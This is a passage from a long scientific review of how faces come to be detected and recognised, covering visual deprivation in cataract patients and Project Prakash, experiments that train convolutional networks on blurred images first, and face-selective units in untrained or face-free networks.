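Face detection is much less impaired. In *The effect of early visual deprivation on the development of face detection*, Mondloch, Segalowitz and colleagues (2013) used Mooney faces, which are photographs reduced to patches of black and white. Single patches do not look like eyes or mouths, so the viewer has to rely on how they are arranged. Eleven patients aged 9 to 20, who had no patterned vision for their first two to five months, saw intact and scrambled versions for a tenth of a second each. They were as accurate and as fast as controls. The task is hard enough that sighted six-year-olds score only 73%.

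A second experiment, with 13 adult patients, suggests that the recovery is not quite complete. The patients recognised 91% of the Mooney faces as faces, the same as controls, and correctly rejected 81% of the scrambled ones, compared with 90% for controls. That difference could be due to chance, but the patients were reliably slower to reject the scrambled faces, taking 654 milliseconds compared with 560 for controls.

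The adults' brain responses were less normal than their behaviour. In sighted adults, EEG shows a dip in voltage, called the N170, about 170 milliseconds after a picture appears. The dip is larger for faces than for most other things. The patients' N170 to the Mooney pictures was more than twice the usual size (−2.74 microvolts against −1.16), and so was an earlier response that depends on simpler visual properties. When patients looked at photographs, those who had waited longer for sight had larger responses, and the length of the wait accounted for 43% of the variation between patients. This was true for faces, houses and objects, so at least part of the change is in vision generally. The patients can detect faces, but their brains seem to work harder at it or do it differently.

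Röder, Ley and colleagues (2013) found nearly the opposite in people who had late surgery for congenital cataracts. Their N170 did not differ between faces and other pictures, whereas it was normal in people whose cataracts had developed after a period of sight. The cortex may be able to form a specialised response to faces after a few months without patterned vision, but not after a much longer time.

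Brain scans of adults treated early fit that interpretation. Mattioni, Rezk and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of a transient neonatal visual deprivation*, showed pictures of faces, bodies, houses, tools and words to 14 adults who had spent between 3 and 143 days without patterned vision. Their early visual cortex carried less information than usual about the pictures' simple visual properties. Further along the ventral pathway, responses to the categories did not differ detectably from controls', and faces activated the usual fusiform and occipital areas. Four of the 14 had been deprived for three weeks or less, so this group had missed less early vision than the patients in most of the behavioural experiments.

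The face-deprived monkeys, by contrast, had weak face areas. They went without faces for longer and had only about a year to catch up, while the treated adults had had decades, which could explain the difference. Competition between inputs could also explain it, as it might for people born blind.

### Project Prakash

In India, many children with treatable cataracts go without surgery for years because their families have little access to medical care. Project Prakash finds and treats such children, and Pawan Sinha's research group studies how they learn to see. When *Restoring Vision through "Project Prakash"* appeared in 2013, the project had screened over 40,000 children and operated on more than 400. Unlike babies, these children can tell an experimenter what they think they are looking at.

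Gandhi, Swami and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of categorical face perception after extended early-onset blindness*, followed five children who gained sight through cataract surgery. According to Packham (2017), in *Children with restored vision demonstrate acquired face perception ability*, they were 9 to 17 years old and had been blind since before their first birthdays. The children sorted 300 images, ranging from patterns that vaguely resembled faces to real faces. Some were non-faces that a face-detection program had wrongly classified as faces.

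A few days after surgery, all five children did poorly and were no more likely to call one kind of image a face than another. Over the following months they began to favour images that looked more like faces, and eventually could tell real faces from lookalikes. Gandhi and colleagues argued that the children should have done well immediately if an inborn face schema had survived the years of blindness.

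This is a fair argument against a detailed schema. A rough template for two eyes above a mouth is harder to test this way, because it would probably match many of the images the program wrongly classified as faces. But it should at least have made the children favour face-like images from the start, and they did not.

The poor start may have other causes. People who gain sight late often find the whole visual world confusing, and a child who cannot yet tell where one object ends and another begins will fail with faces even if the brain contains a template for them. Testing the children on another category, for example by asking them to tell chairs from similar objects, would show how much of the initial failure was specific to faces. Conspec is also supposed to turn the eyes toward a face, which is a different task from judging whether a picture shows one.

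The longer-term outlook for these children is mixed. Ostrovsky, Andalman and Sinha (2006), in *Vision Following Extended Congenital Blindness*, tested a woman who had been blind until she was 12. Twenty years after surgery, her acuity was still poor, but she was proficient at many complex visual tasks. The results for recognizing individuals are less promising. Gilad-Gutnick, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Face-specific identification impairments following sight-providing treatment*, gave late-treated patients memory tests of the same format for faces, flowers and bicycles. Patients who had almost no patterned vision before surgery were near chance on all three at first. Three or more years later, they had improved on flowers and bicycles but not on faces.

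Responding to another person's gaze may also remain difficult. *Head turning is an effective cue for gaze following* describes an experiment in which 23 treated children saw a man's face and then touched a balloon on one side of a screen. Sighted children were quicker if the man had been looking toward the balloon, even when the pictures were blurred, but the treated children were not. The patients in Geldart's experiment, who were treated in infancy, could match directions of gaze, but matching is a deliberate judgement, whereas the balloon task measures an automatic response.

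### Why recognition suffers more than detection

Poor acuity at the time of testing is the easiest explanation to reject. In the 2001 experiment, the patients' acuity ranged from 20/25 to 20/80. It did not predict how well they judged spacing, and it was good enough for them to score normally on features. Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues gave sighted children goggles that reduced their acuity to 20/200, slightly worse than the patients' average. These children still did better than the patients on both face tests, but not reliably better on flowers or bicycles. Maurer adds that people born with a cataract in only one eye can have the same trouble with spacing if the loss mainly affected input to the right side of the brain, even though their other eye is good.

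A loss of general visual skill explains more, although it wrongly predicts that early-treated patients will have trouble with the spacing of windows in a house. These patients are also bad at seeing the overall direction in which a cloud of dots is drifting. They need at least 40% of the dots to move together, whereas other adults need about 8%. Judging the dots and judging the layout of a face both require combining information from different places, so one weakness could affect both.

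That contrast suggests a problem specific to faces, but it may instead reflect the patients' lack of expertise. Sighted adults have spent years learning to tell upright human faces apart but have no such practice with monkeys or houses. The patients match them in the categories where neither group is expert. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need patients who had spent years learning to distinguish members of some other category, such as birds.

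Le Grand and colleagues favoured a critical period, a limited time in which the brain must receive a certain kind of input to develop normally. On their account, a newborn's blurred view of faces sets up circuits that the child will use years later to judge spacing. Maurer calls such delayed damage a "sleeper effect" because it affects an ability that sighted infants do not yet have when the deprivation occurs. Critical periods evidently differ between skills. Cataracts that develop at any time in the first ten years harm acuity, but those that develop after birth, even within the first year, do not harm the perception of drifting dots. Face detection seems to have no critical period that ends comparably early, since Gandhi's patients learned it at ages 9 to 17.

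The type of vision may matter as well as its timing. In the L V Prasad Eye Institute's *Sight and Sound*, Brigitte Röder suggests that early vision with the fovea is crucial for face processing. This would fit the proto-map account, which also depends on central vision.

The other proposal is the high initial acuity hypothesis. In *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018) suggested that treated children start with vision that is too sharp, and so never learn to combine information across a whole face. Gilad-Gutnick's team found some support for this in a second group of patients, whose vision before surgery was blurred but at least as sharp as a newborn's. This group improved on faces as well as objects. But the samples were small, and the overall statistical test did not confirm that the two groups had improved in different ways. The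 second group had also had some patterned vision in childhood and may have had it in early infancy, in which case a critical period could also explain their improvement on faces.

The hypothesis fits the infants treated in Toronto less well, because they first saw with the acuity of a newborn and so had a period of blurred vision, though a short one. If starting with sharp vision harms them, a few hours or days of blur must be too little to prevent the harm, and it is not yet clear how much would be enough.

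### A detector that might have faded

Gandhi's five patients show that a child can learn to detect faces long after infancy, apparently without an inborn detector that works from the first day of sight. General learning must therefore be able to produce the ability. But a ten-year-old knows from touch that a face has two eyes above a mouth, and can ask what things are. A newborn has neither advantage, so the result does not show that newborns learn to detect faces in the same way.

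The same observations would fit a face schema that is present at birth but disappears during long blindness, a possibility Gandhi and colleagues accept. Unused connections in the visual system do weaken, and the infants in Toronto may have shown the effect of such a schema before it disappeared. Four of them preferred a face-like pattern within an hour of first seeing clearly, after as much as 25 weeks without patterned vision, while the children treated at ages 9 to 17 showed no preference. Perhaps the bias survives months of deprivation but not years. Or perhaps it never disappears, and the older children would have looked toward a face-like pattern that they could not yet name.

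Tracking older children's eyes in the first hours after surgery could separate these possibilities. The test would need a top-heavy control pattern, and nystagmus would make the recordings difficult. If the children looked towards the face-like pattern, an inborn bias would have survived years of blindness but would not be enough for them to recognise a face. If they did not, the detector could have decayed or never existed, and only testing infants treated much earlier could show which.

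## Does starting with blurred images help a network learn?

Children who gain sight after cataract surgery often have lasting trouble recognising faces. The high initial acuity hypothesis is that part of this trouble comes from how sharp their first views are. Researchers have tested the idea by training artificial networks on blurred images first and sharp ones later (blur-first training).

Their experiments bear on three claims that are easy to confuse. The most modest is that a network trained partly on blurred images performs better on blurred images, and the evidence for this is good. A stronger claim is that blurred images help more at the start of training than when mixed in throughout, but there is little evidence for it. The strongest claim is that human infants benefit from their own blurry early vision, and there is even less evidence for that.

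### How blur could widen a network's filters

A filter in the first layer of a convolutional network covers only a small patch of the image. In a sharp photograph, a small patch can hold the corner of an eye or the edge of a nostril, which may be enough to tell two people apart. Blur removes that detail and leaves most small patches nearly uniform. To reduce its errors, the network has to compare light and dark over larger areas, so training produces wider filters. (The designers fix the grid of weights. A "wide" filter is one whose learned pattern is coarse and fills more of that grid.)

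Vogelsang and colleagues proposed in 2018 that something similar happens in the infant's cortex, and that the wide filters remain after vision sharpens. A child whose vision is sharp from the start could rely on local detail and might never develop such filters.

Researchers usually imitate poor acuity with Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ pixels. The blur multiplies the contrast of the stripes that make up a picture by

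exp(−2π²σ²f²)

where f is their spatial frequency in cycles per pixel. Setting this expression to one half gives the frequency at which contrast halves:

f = √(ln 2 / 2π²σ²) ≈ 0.187 / σ

A blur with σ = 4 pixels halves contrast at about 0.047 cycles per pixel, or 4.7 cycles across a face that fills a 100-pixel image. The table shows how much contrast remains for coarser and finer detail in this image.

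| Detail, in cycles across the face | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 97% | 88% |
| 4 | 97% | 88% | 60% |
| 8 | 88% | 60% | 13% |
| 16 | 60% | 13% | 0.03% |

The basic layout of two dark eyes, at about two cycles, remains visible even with the strongest of these blurs, but the detail adults mostly use to identify people, at 8 to 16 cycles, largely disappears.

Experiments usually approximate a newborn's acuity of 20/600 with a blur of σ = 4 pixels on a 100-pixel image, but the match is loose. A newborn needs strong contrast to see anything, whereas a network can amplify the 13% of the contrast that remains at 8 cycles per image. The same σ also blurs a larger image less, so σ values from different experiments can be compared only after each is divided by its image width.

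### The original face experiment

Vogelsang's team trained a version of AlexNet to name the people in FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs. The images were 100 pixels wide, and the first-layer filters were unusually large at 22 by 22 pixels. Training lasted 500 epochs, or passes through the training images. One network trained on blurred faces (σ = 4) for 250 epochs and then on sharp faces for 250. A second trained in the reverse order, a third only on sharp faces and a fourth only on blurred ones. The team then tested all four on new photographs at blur levels from σ = 0 to σ = 4.

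The network trained on blurred images first did best across the whole range of blur. According to the National Eye Institute's *NIH-funded study proposes blurry vision in babies may guide brain development* (2018), training on the same images with the sharp ones first gave worse results, and training only on sharp images gave worse results still. Blurred faces widened the network's filters whenever they appeared in training, and sharp faces shown afterward did not narrow them again, even when the blurred period had been short.

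However, Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019) pointed out in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima* that the sharp-only network beat the blur-first one on sharp test images. The advantage of starting with blur therefore depends on including blurred images in the test. Vogelsang's team included them because a distant face reaches the eye with less detail than a near one.

### Mixed images and distant faces

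Katzhendler and Weinshall repeated the experiment with the same kind of network and 100 photographs of each of 438 people, and got the same ranking of the four training orders. Then they added a fifth condition, in which the network saw blurred and sharp versions of every photograph in random order, without increasing the number of training steps. This network did better than the blur-first one at every level of blur.

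They argue that if adults often see blurred images, which is the reason for including them in the test, a child who starts with sharp vision will see them too. Sharp-only training is therefore a poor model of such a child, and mixed training is a better one. A child with a normal start would see blurred images first and a mixture later.

Katzhendler and Weinshall trained one network on mixed images for 500 epochs, and another on blurred images for 250 epochs before the same 500 epochs of mixed ones. The network without the blurred start was more accurate at every level of blur, although it had trained for less time. They suspect that the blurred phase leaves the weights at a bad starting point for later training. They ran each version only three times, but the difference was consistent.

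They also doubted that a blurred face is a good model of a distant one, because a distant face is small. When they shrank the test faces instead of blurring them, to as little as 12% of their original width on a blank background, the sharp-only network did better than the blur-first one at every size. When they also shrank half of the images in the later training, starting with sharp images still worked as well or better.

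The smallest faces in this test were only 12 pixels wide, so each would fit inside a single first-layer filter, and a tendency to combine information over wide areas could hardly help. Such small images are a fair model of distant faces, but *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* notes that people also see blur when their eyes are focused at the wrong depth and when something lies far from the centre of gaze. Test images that are blurred but not shrunk are a reasonable model of those cases.

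Wide filters are supposed to help with tasks that involve a whole image. Katzhendler and Weinshall tested this by using the activity in one layer of a trained network as a description of each new image, then training a simple classifier on those descriptions. The new tasks were naming unfamiliar people, sorting photographs into 67 kinds of indoor scene, and sorting them into 102 kinds of flower. Descriptions from sharp-only training worked better than those from blur-first training, even though they came from narrower filters. With unfamiliar faces, the gap shrank as the researchers weakened the blur, so σ = 4 may have been too strong.

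This seriously weakens the case for the proposed mechanism but does not rule it out. Patients who lacked vision early in life have particular trouble judging the spacing of the eyes and mouth, and none of these tasks isolates that skill. A network with wide filters might be better at judging spacing even if it is worse at identifying unfamiliar faces.

The critique also appeared as a letter, *Potential upside of high initial visual acuity?* (2019). Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2019) maintained in *Response to Katzhendler and Weinshall* that a degraded start "may be adaptive". Three members of the group, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha (2025), have since accepted that, for training networks, randomly mixed blur can produce more robust object recognition than a strict developmental sequence. They do so in *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early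 Visual Development*, citing *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* among other papers.

### Why the benefit lasted for faces but not for objects

The 2018 experiment used only faces. Jang and Tong (2021), in *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence of blurry to clear images*, trained one AlexNet on the faces of 395 celebrities and another on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Both networks started with images 224 pixels wide, blurred at σ = 8. Relative to image size, this blur was slightly weaker than the one used in 2018. It then fell in stages to σ = 4, 2, 1 and 0.

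At the end of the sequence, the face network recognised blurred faces about as well as 20 human volunteers did. It also did better than a network trained only on sharp images at σ = 12 and σ = 16, although its own training had not included blurs that strong. At σ = 12, the sharp-only network was close to chance, while people still named more than half of the faces.

The object network quickly lost its ability to classify heavily blurred images. After the first stage of training, it correctly classified 19.2% of images blurred at σ = 8. After the second stage, at σ = 4, its accuracy at σ = 8 fell to 0.37%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. By the end of training, it classified blurred images hardly better than a network trained only on sharp objects. Its first-layer filters started wide and then shrank, so wide filters do not always stay wide when training moves to sharp images.

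The difference probably depends on how much each network still had to learn. The face network was making almost no errors on its training images by the time the blur reached σ = 4. Its loss was small, so the later, sharper images changed its filters very little. The object network was still making many errors. It reduced them by learning to use the detail added at each sharper stage, and this overwrote what it had learned before.

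Jang and Tong concluded that faces are special in being recognisable from the same coarse features across a range of blur. They ruled out several simpler explanations. The object network still lost its robustness to blur when they gave the objects the same balance of coarse and fine detail as the faces. Removing all detail finer than 16 cycles per image preserved some robustness to mild blur, but lowered accuracy on clear images. Networks that learned to distinguish 116 breeds of dog, 52 species of bird, or only living from non-living things also kept little robustness.

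However, the face task also had only about 117 training photographs per person, roughly a tenth of the number per category in ImageNet. A network can reach near-perfect scores more easily on a small set of images, and further training then changes it little. Training on a thousand or more photographs of each person would show how much of the lasting benefit comes from faces and how much from the size of the training set.

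The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, should also affect how much early learning survives. Brains become less plastic with age, and the 2025 plasticity simulations imitated this by lowering the learning rate halfway through training. The simulations trained AlexNet for 50 epochs on ImageNet photographs blurred with σ = 4, then for another 50 on sharp ones. Even with a constant learning rate, this order gave better overall results on sharp and blurred images together than sharp-only, blurred-only or sharp-first training, though it fell well short of full robustness.

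This result for objects is better than Jang and Tong's, perhaps because the blur was milder. It halved contrast at about 11 cycles across the image, compared with 5 in Jang and Tong's first stage, so the blurred and sharp images shared more useful detail.

Lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 or less added at most 6 percentage points, mainly on blurred images. The gain was smaller in ResNet, a deeper type of network. Networks that had never had a blurred start also improved a little, so part of the gain comes from better training in general. Of the 96 first-layer filters, 57, slightly more than half, were tuned to coarser detail under the falling rate than under the constant one. The exact timing of the drop and whether the changes were gradual made little difference.

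The 2018 paper presented the high initial acuity hypothesis as a simpler alternative to a critical period. In the plasticity simulations, a decline in plasticity protects the benefits of early blur, so the two explanations could work together. The effect is too small to suggest that either depends on the other.

### Learning categories from grey images

Most of these experiments measured how well a network handles blurred images. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* tested whether training first on blurred images also improves accuracy on sharp ones. Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr reasoned that things in the same everyday category, such as dogs or tables, share an overall shape but differ in fine detail, so hiding the detail at first might make the categories easier to learn.

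The researchers trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on 565 everyday categories, running each version ten times. In the blur-first versions, the amount of blur (σ) fell from 5 to 0.25 over the first 50 of 300 epochs. With greyscale images, the blur-first networks ended up more accurate than the sharp-only ones. They kept an advantage when retrained on sharp ImageNet photographs, and the advantage extended to narrower categories such as breeds of dog.

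Starting with blurred images gave little or no benefit when the images were in colour, and the colour networks were more accurate overall. The benefit in greyscale also depended on a constant learning rate. All the networks performed about equally well in early tests with a scheduler, a common tool that adjusts the learning rate during training. The researchers suggest that the scheduler made learning so efficient that simpler images didn't improve it further.

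They argue that greyscale images are closer to what young infants see. But infants' colour vision matures faster than their acuity, so a realistic simulation would introduce colour while the images were still blurred. The networks also did better when σ fell at a steady rate than when it followed a curve closer to the growth of infant acuity. The benefit seems to depend more on how well the network is learning anyway than on how closely its training resembles infancy. The experiment had no mixed condition, so we cannot tell from it whether the blurred images had to come first.

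### Contrast, colour and timing

A newborn's vision is limited in ways besides acuity. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) combined decades of measurements into a training schedule that follows how acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision develop from birth to age 25. In one version, each epoch represented two months of life.

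Their main measure was shape bias. Test images combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, for example a cat with the skin of an elephant. If N_shape is the number of answers that match the shape and N_texture the number that match the texture, then

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

Adults have a shape bias of about 0.96. A ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million sharp colour images had a shape bias of 0.34 and classified 63.0% of ordinary images correctly. With settings chosen to protect accuracy, the developmental schedule raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. A more balanced version raised shape bias to 0.83 but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy, and a third version reached a shape bias of 0.90.

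These large gains extended to other tests. Under severe noise, blur or bad weather, the balanced version was about twice as accurate as the standard network. Under one strong attack, which made small changes to images calculated to cause errors, the balanced version got 39% right, compared with 11% for the standard network.

Very little of this came from blur, however. Lu and colleagues trained separate networks with different parts of the schedule:

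| What matured during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Nothing (sharp colour images throughout) | 0.34 |
| Acuity | 0.41 |
| Acuity and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast sensitivity | 0.73 |
| Acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour | 0.85 |

Maturing acuity alone accounted for 0.07 of a total rise of 0.51. Each figure comes from a single trained network, but the gap between the effects of acuity and contrast sensitivity is too wide to come from chance variation in training.

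The two are not entirely separate, because of how the researchers simulated poor contrast sensitivity. They broke each image into its component stripes and deleted every component with less power than a threshold:

T = P_max · β · (1 − C) / max(t / λ, 1)

Here P_max is the power of the strongest component, C is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, and t is the simulated age in months. The constants β and λ set how high the threshold starts and how quickly it falls. If β is 0.0001 and C is close to zero, a newborn network loses every component with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power. Fine detail in photographs tends to be weak, so this threshold removes much of it, as blur does. Unlike blur, though, it keeps fine components that are strong, and these carry much of an object's outline. Experiments that use only blur may therefore have left out the more important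 part of a newborn's poor vision, which is low sensitivity to contrast.

The initial lack of colour may also contribute. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025), in *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, trained AlexNet on blurred grey images for 100 epochs, then on sharp colour images for another 100. Many first-layer filters became sensitive to coarse patterns and insensitive to colour, like magnocellular neurons, which carry coarse, mostly colourless signals from the eye to the brain. The network also had a stronger shape bias than one trained on sharp colour images throughout. Deleting less than a quarter of its filters, starting with those least sensitive to colour, removed that bias.

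This shows that a blurred and colourless start could produce neurons of this kind, but not that it does so in infants. The division between magnocellular and other neurons begins in the retina, where it may form without visual experience.

Vogelsang (2025) extended the idea to time by blurring together successive moments in video clips from Something-Something V2, a dataset in which the order of events is crucial. Networks that began with this temporal blur developed filters that covered longer stretches of time, and kept them when the clips became clear. They also generalised better than networks trained with clear timing throughout or with spatial blur alone. Neither comparison shows whether the temporal blur had to come first.

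### Order against variety

A network trained on blurred images before sharp ones differs from a network trained only on sharp images both in seeing blurred images and in seeing them first. Comparing the two networks cannot separate these effects, so testing whether the order matters requires a comparison with a network that sees a similar mixture of images in a different order.

*Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (Raj and Gandhi, 2025) provides the most useful figures. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. For the first 13 of 200 epochs, every image had a blur of σ = 2, which is severe for an image 32 pixels wide. For the next 27 epochs most images had a blur of σ = 1, and after that most were sharp. To keep the network from forgetting, they continued to include images at earlier levels of blur,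 and about 20% of the images were still blurred in the final stage. They tested the networks on clean photographs and on ones with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, snow and defocus.

| Training | Error on clean images | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp images only | 5.43% | 24.60% |
| 20% of images blurred throughout | 6.18% | 18.02% |
| Blur first, with replay | 6.63% | 17.58% |
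| Blur first, then an abrupt change to sharp images | 20.21% | 23.52% |
| Sharp first, then increasing blur | 14.95% | 35.98% |
| AutoAugment (a standard set of varied distortions) | 4.78% | 18.21% |

The lower corruption error of Raj and Gandhi's blur-first schedule is weak evidence for starting with blur, though they treat it as support. Blurring a fifth of the images throughout training cut the corruption error by 6.58 percentage points, and putting the blur first cut it by only another 0.44. Their schedule averaged 18.78% in a different set of three runs, so the extra 0.44 is well within the variation between runs. Blurring a fifth of the images throughout also gave a lower error on clean photographs.

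The sharp-first network spent its last 160 epochs mainly on heavily blurred images and saw far more blur than the blur-first network did. Its poor result is not clear evidence that order matters, because the two networks' training differed in more than the order of the images.

Raj and Gandhi blame the abrupt version's poor performance on forgetting. Forgetting might explain its errors on corrupted images, but it hardly explains a 20% error on clean ones, because the network trained on clean images for the last 180 epochs. The result fits better with earlier work by Achille and colleagues, who found that blur at the start of training can permanently reduce a network's accuracy. Raj and Gandhi set out to challenge that conclusion, but their own schedule seems to have avoided most of the damage because it used replay.

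The schedule adds almost no computing time (3,768 seconds of training against 3,729), but it can substantially reduce accuracy on clean images. With a 50-layer ResNet and larger photographs in 100 categories, error on corrupted images fell from 51.9% to 49.0%, while error on clean ones rose from 11.0% to 16.0%. AutoAugment, which is not modeled on infant vision, made the small network almost as robust as the blur-first schedule did and also reduced its error on clean images. Combining the two brought error down to 15.04% on corrupted images, with 6.07% on clean ones, so blur may still be worth adding when robustness matters most.

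The best evidence that order matters comes from Lu and colleagues. They shuffled the sensitivity values from their developmental schedule, so that a network got the same range of simulated ages out of order. The network trained in the natural order had a clearly stronger shape bias from a simulated age of about 20 months onward. Unlike the comparisons with sharp-only training, this one keeps the variety in the training images roughly constant.

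However, the schedule included contrast and colour as well as blur, and blur alone had contributed little. An effect of the combined schedule's order therefore does not show that blurred images need to come first. When researchers have directly compared blur-first with mixed training, mixed training has done better or about as well. Including blurred images throughout training is the sensible choice for a network that needs to handle blur.

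### Whether infants benefit from a blurred start

An infant cannot start with mixed training, because its eyes pass only coarse detail for the first months. Later it sees a mixture of sharp and blurred views, as adults do. A blurred start therefore helps only if it improves on what that later mixture would teach by itself. Of these experiments, Katzhendler and Weinshall's comparison of mixed training with and without a blurred start comes closest to testing this, and the blurred start made the network worse.

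Lu and colleagues offer a reason why the order could still suit humans. A network can train on degraded images before it is used on perfect ones, but a child has to use its vision while it learns. Poor vision does the least harm in infancy, when parents watch out for the child, so an early period of it would be better than lapses throughout life. This is plausible for contrast and colour but less convincing for blur, because the edges of the visual field and objects at the wrong depth supply blurred images at every age, even when vision is good. Jang and Tong think this lifelong experience, rather than infancy, explains why adults recognise blurred objects so well.

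A blurred start might help infants without being adaptive in the sense of having evolved for that purpose. A newborn's foveal cones are immature, which would cause some blur whether or not it was useful. The network experiments can show at most that blur would be useful. To show that evolution favoured it, researchers would need evidence that human eyes could have matured sooner and that natural selection slowed their development.

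The networks also learn from a label on every image, which infants don't get. Sinha warned against treating the networks as equivalent to human vision, although he thinks their early layers resemble the brain's closely enough to be informative. The National Eye Institute still suggested that children might benefit if their acuity improved more gradually after cataract surgery. The simulations are much too weak to justify deliberately blurring a child's sight, particularly when a critical period may be ending.

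These experiments don't show whether a blurred start helps a network detect faces, because their face networks all learned to tell people apart. Detection could be the task it helps most, since even strong blur preserves the basic layout of a face.

Researchers could test this with head-camera video from young infants. Two networks would learn without labels from the same recordings, but only one would start with blurred versions. Both would then be given the same mixture of sharp and blurred scenes. The tests should include detecting faces among lookalikes and judging the spacing of the eyes and mouth. If the blurred start helped only with spacing, that would support the high initial acuity hypothesis as an account of the patients' trouble. If it also helped with detection, poor eyesight would partly explain how infants come to know what a face is.

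## Face-selective units in networks never trained on faces

The blur-first experiments used networks trained to identify people, so they could not show whether a network needs training on faces to distinguish them from other objects. Other researchers have excluded faces from the training images or tested untrained networks. Some units in these networks still respond more to faces than to other objects. The implications for infants depend on how the researchers identified those units and how much information about faces they gave the network before testing it.

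### Counting face-selective units

A unit is the output of one filter at one position in the image, and researchers treat it as a rough counterpart of a neuron. They call a unit face-selective if it responds reliably more to faces than to other pictures. As with brain scans, the result depends on which other pictures are used. Ponce, Livingstone and Kreiman note that monkeys' face neurons also respond partly to clocks, fruits and single eyes, so a neuron that counts as face-selective when faces are compared with chairs might not when they are compared with clocks.

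The number of units counted as face-selective depends on the criterion too. In *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, a neuron had to respond at least twice as strongly to faces as to bodies and fruits. Many experiments use a statistical test instead, and with enough pictures even a tiny difference will pass. The test's threshold also changes the count. In one patient described in *A tight relationship between BOLD fMRI activation/deactivation and increase/decrease in single neuron*, 98.1% of the visually responsive neurons were face-selective at p < 0.05, and 86.5% at p < 0.01.

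In a large network, a loose threshold lets many units through by luck. The fifth layer of AlexNet has 256 filters at 13 × 13 positions, which makes 43,264 units. Suppose that none of them prefers any kind of picture, and that researchers compare faces with one other category. Half of the false positives will favour faces, so at a threshold of p the expected number is

E = 43,264 × p / 2

Far fewer units count as face-selective when their average response to faces must exceed their average response to each of five other categories. The figures in the table account for the use of the same face pictures in all five comparisons.

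| Threshold | Units expected by chance, one comparison category | Units expected by chance, five comparison categories |
|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05 | 1,082 | 18 |
| p < 0.001 | 22 | 0.01 |

### A network with random weights

Seungdae Baek and colleagues used the strictest of these four combinations in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*. They gave AlexNet random weights and showed it 200 grey pictures each of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. Across 100 such networks, an average of 250 units in the fifth layer (0.58%) responded more to faces than to any other category. Chance variation among the pictures would have produced almost none. The first two layers had hardly any such units, so the preference depends on several stages of filtering.

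However, the chance calculation wrongly assumes that the units have no preferences. A random filter is a random pattern of light and dark, so it matches some kinds of picture better than others. In one group of units Baek's team examined closely, 465 preferred faces, but 772 preferred horns, 107 flowers, 63 chairs and 7 hands. The team also found units selective for 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. A category tended to have more of these units if the network responded similarly to all the pictures in it and differently to pictures in other categories.

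The team concluded that faces may not be a special case. If so, random wiring alone cannot explain why newborns turn toward faces, because it would give them at least as much reason to turn toward horns.

To find which patterns the units responded to most strongly, the researchers showed the network light and dark blobs at random positions, added the blobs together with each weighted by a unit's response, and repeated the process 100 times. For face-selective units, the result looked roughly like a face. This is not very surprising, because searching thousands of random blotches for the best matches to 200 centred photographs of faces would also turn up blotches that looked a little like faces.

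The units' responses to new pictures are better evidence. They responded more to four new sets of faces than to non-face pictures, and less to faces that were scrambled or upside down. But all four new sets contained only faces. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) changed the other categories as well in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. They too found apparently selective units in an untrained AlexNet, but the selectivity did not carry over to a second set of pictures. Janini and Cichy (2026) got the same result with an untrained ResNet-50 in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*. The units in untrained networks may therefore respond to whatever happens to separate faces from objects in one collection of pictures.

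Researchers have had a similar dispute over units that seem to respond to the number of items in a picture. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reexamined a report that 9.6% of the units in a trained network were selective for number. That report used seven pictures for each combination of conditions. With 20 pictures the share fell to about 2%, and with more it fell to zero. Baek's experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because it used 200 pictures per category, but an unlucky choice of categories could still have skewed its result.

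### Why the classifier's own training matters

Baek and colleagues also tested whether the random network could detect faces. They recorded its responses to 40 faces and 40 other pictures and used them to train a support vector machine, a program that learns the best boundary between two labelled groups. The program then sorted new pictures into faces and non-faces. It did about as well with only the 465 face-selective units as with all 43,264 units. It also succeeded with units selective for other categories, but not with units selective for none.

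The classifier learned from labelled examples which of the untrained network's responses indicated a face, and a newborn gets no labels. The researchers had also used 200 pictures of faces to find the selective units. In a randomly wired brain, those units would be in different places in each baby, so genes could not specify in advance which ones should make the baby turn its head. Random wiring could be a kind of prior that makes faces easier to learn, but it does not provide a detector that works at birth.

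The team then trained the networks to see how the initial selectivity would change. Training on 500 ImageNet categories with no recognisable faces made the units less selective and the classifier worse at detecting faces. Training that included faces as a labelled category made the units more selective and improved detection. Training on the ordinary ImageNet collection, in which people's faces appear but "face" is not a category, also made the units less selective. Evidently, exposure to faces was not enough to preserve the selectivity in these networks, which also had to be trained on a task that required telling faces from other things.

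Baek's team compared the networks' loss of selectivity to that in the monkeys raised without seeing faces. The networks' loss shows how a weak initial preference could fade as a system learns about other things. But there is little evidence that the monkey cortex starts with such a preference. The team cited scans of one-month-old monkeys, whereas *Development of the macaque face-patch system* reported no robust selectivity for categories before about 200 days.

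### AlexNet trained without faces

Xu and colleagues asked whether learning about other things could prepare a network for faces. They used a face-detection program to filter out ImageNet images with faces, then had two people check the rest. They removed any image that either person thought contained a human or other primate face, including cartoons and artworks, and dropped categories with too few images left. They then trained AlexNet to classify the remaining 662,619 images into 736 categories.

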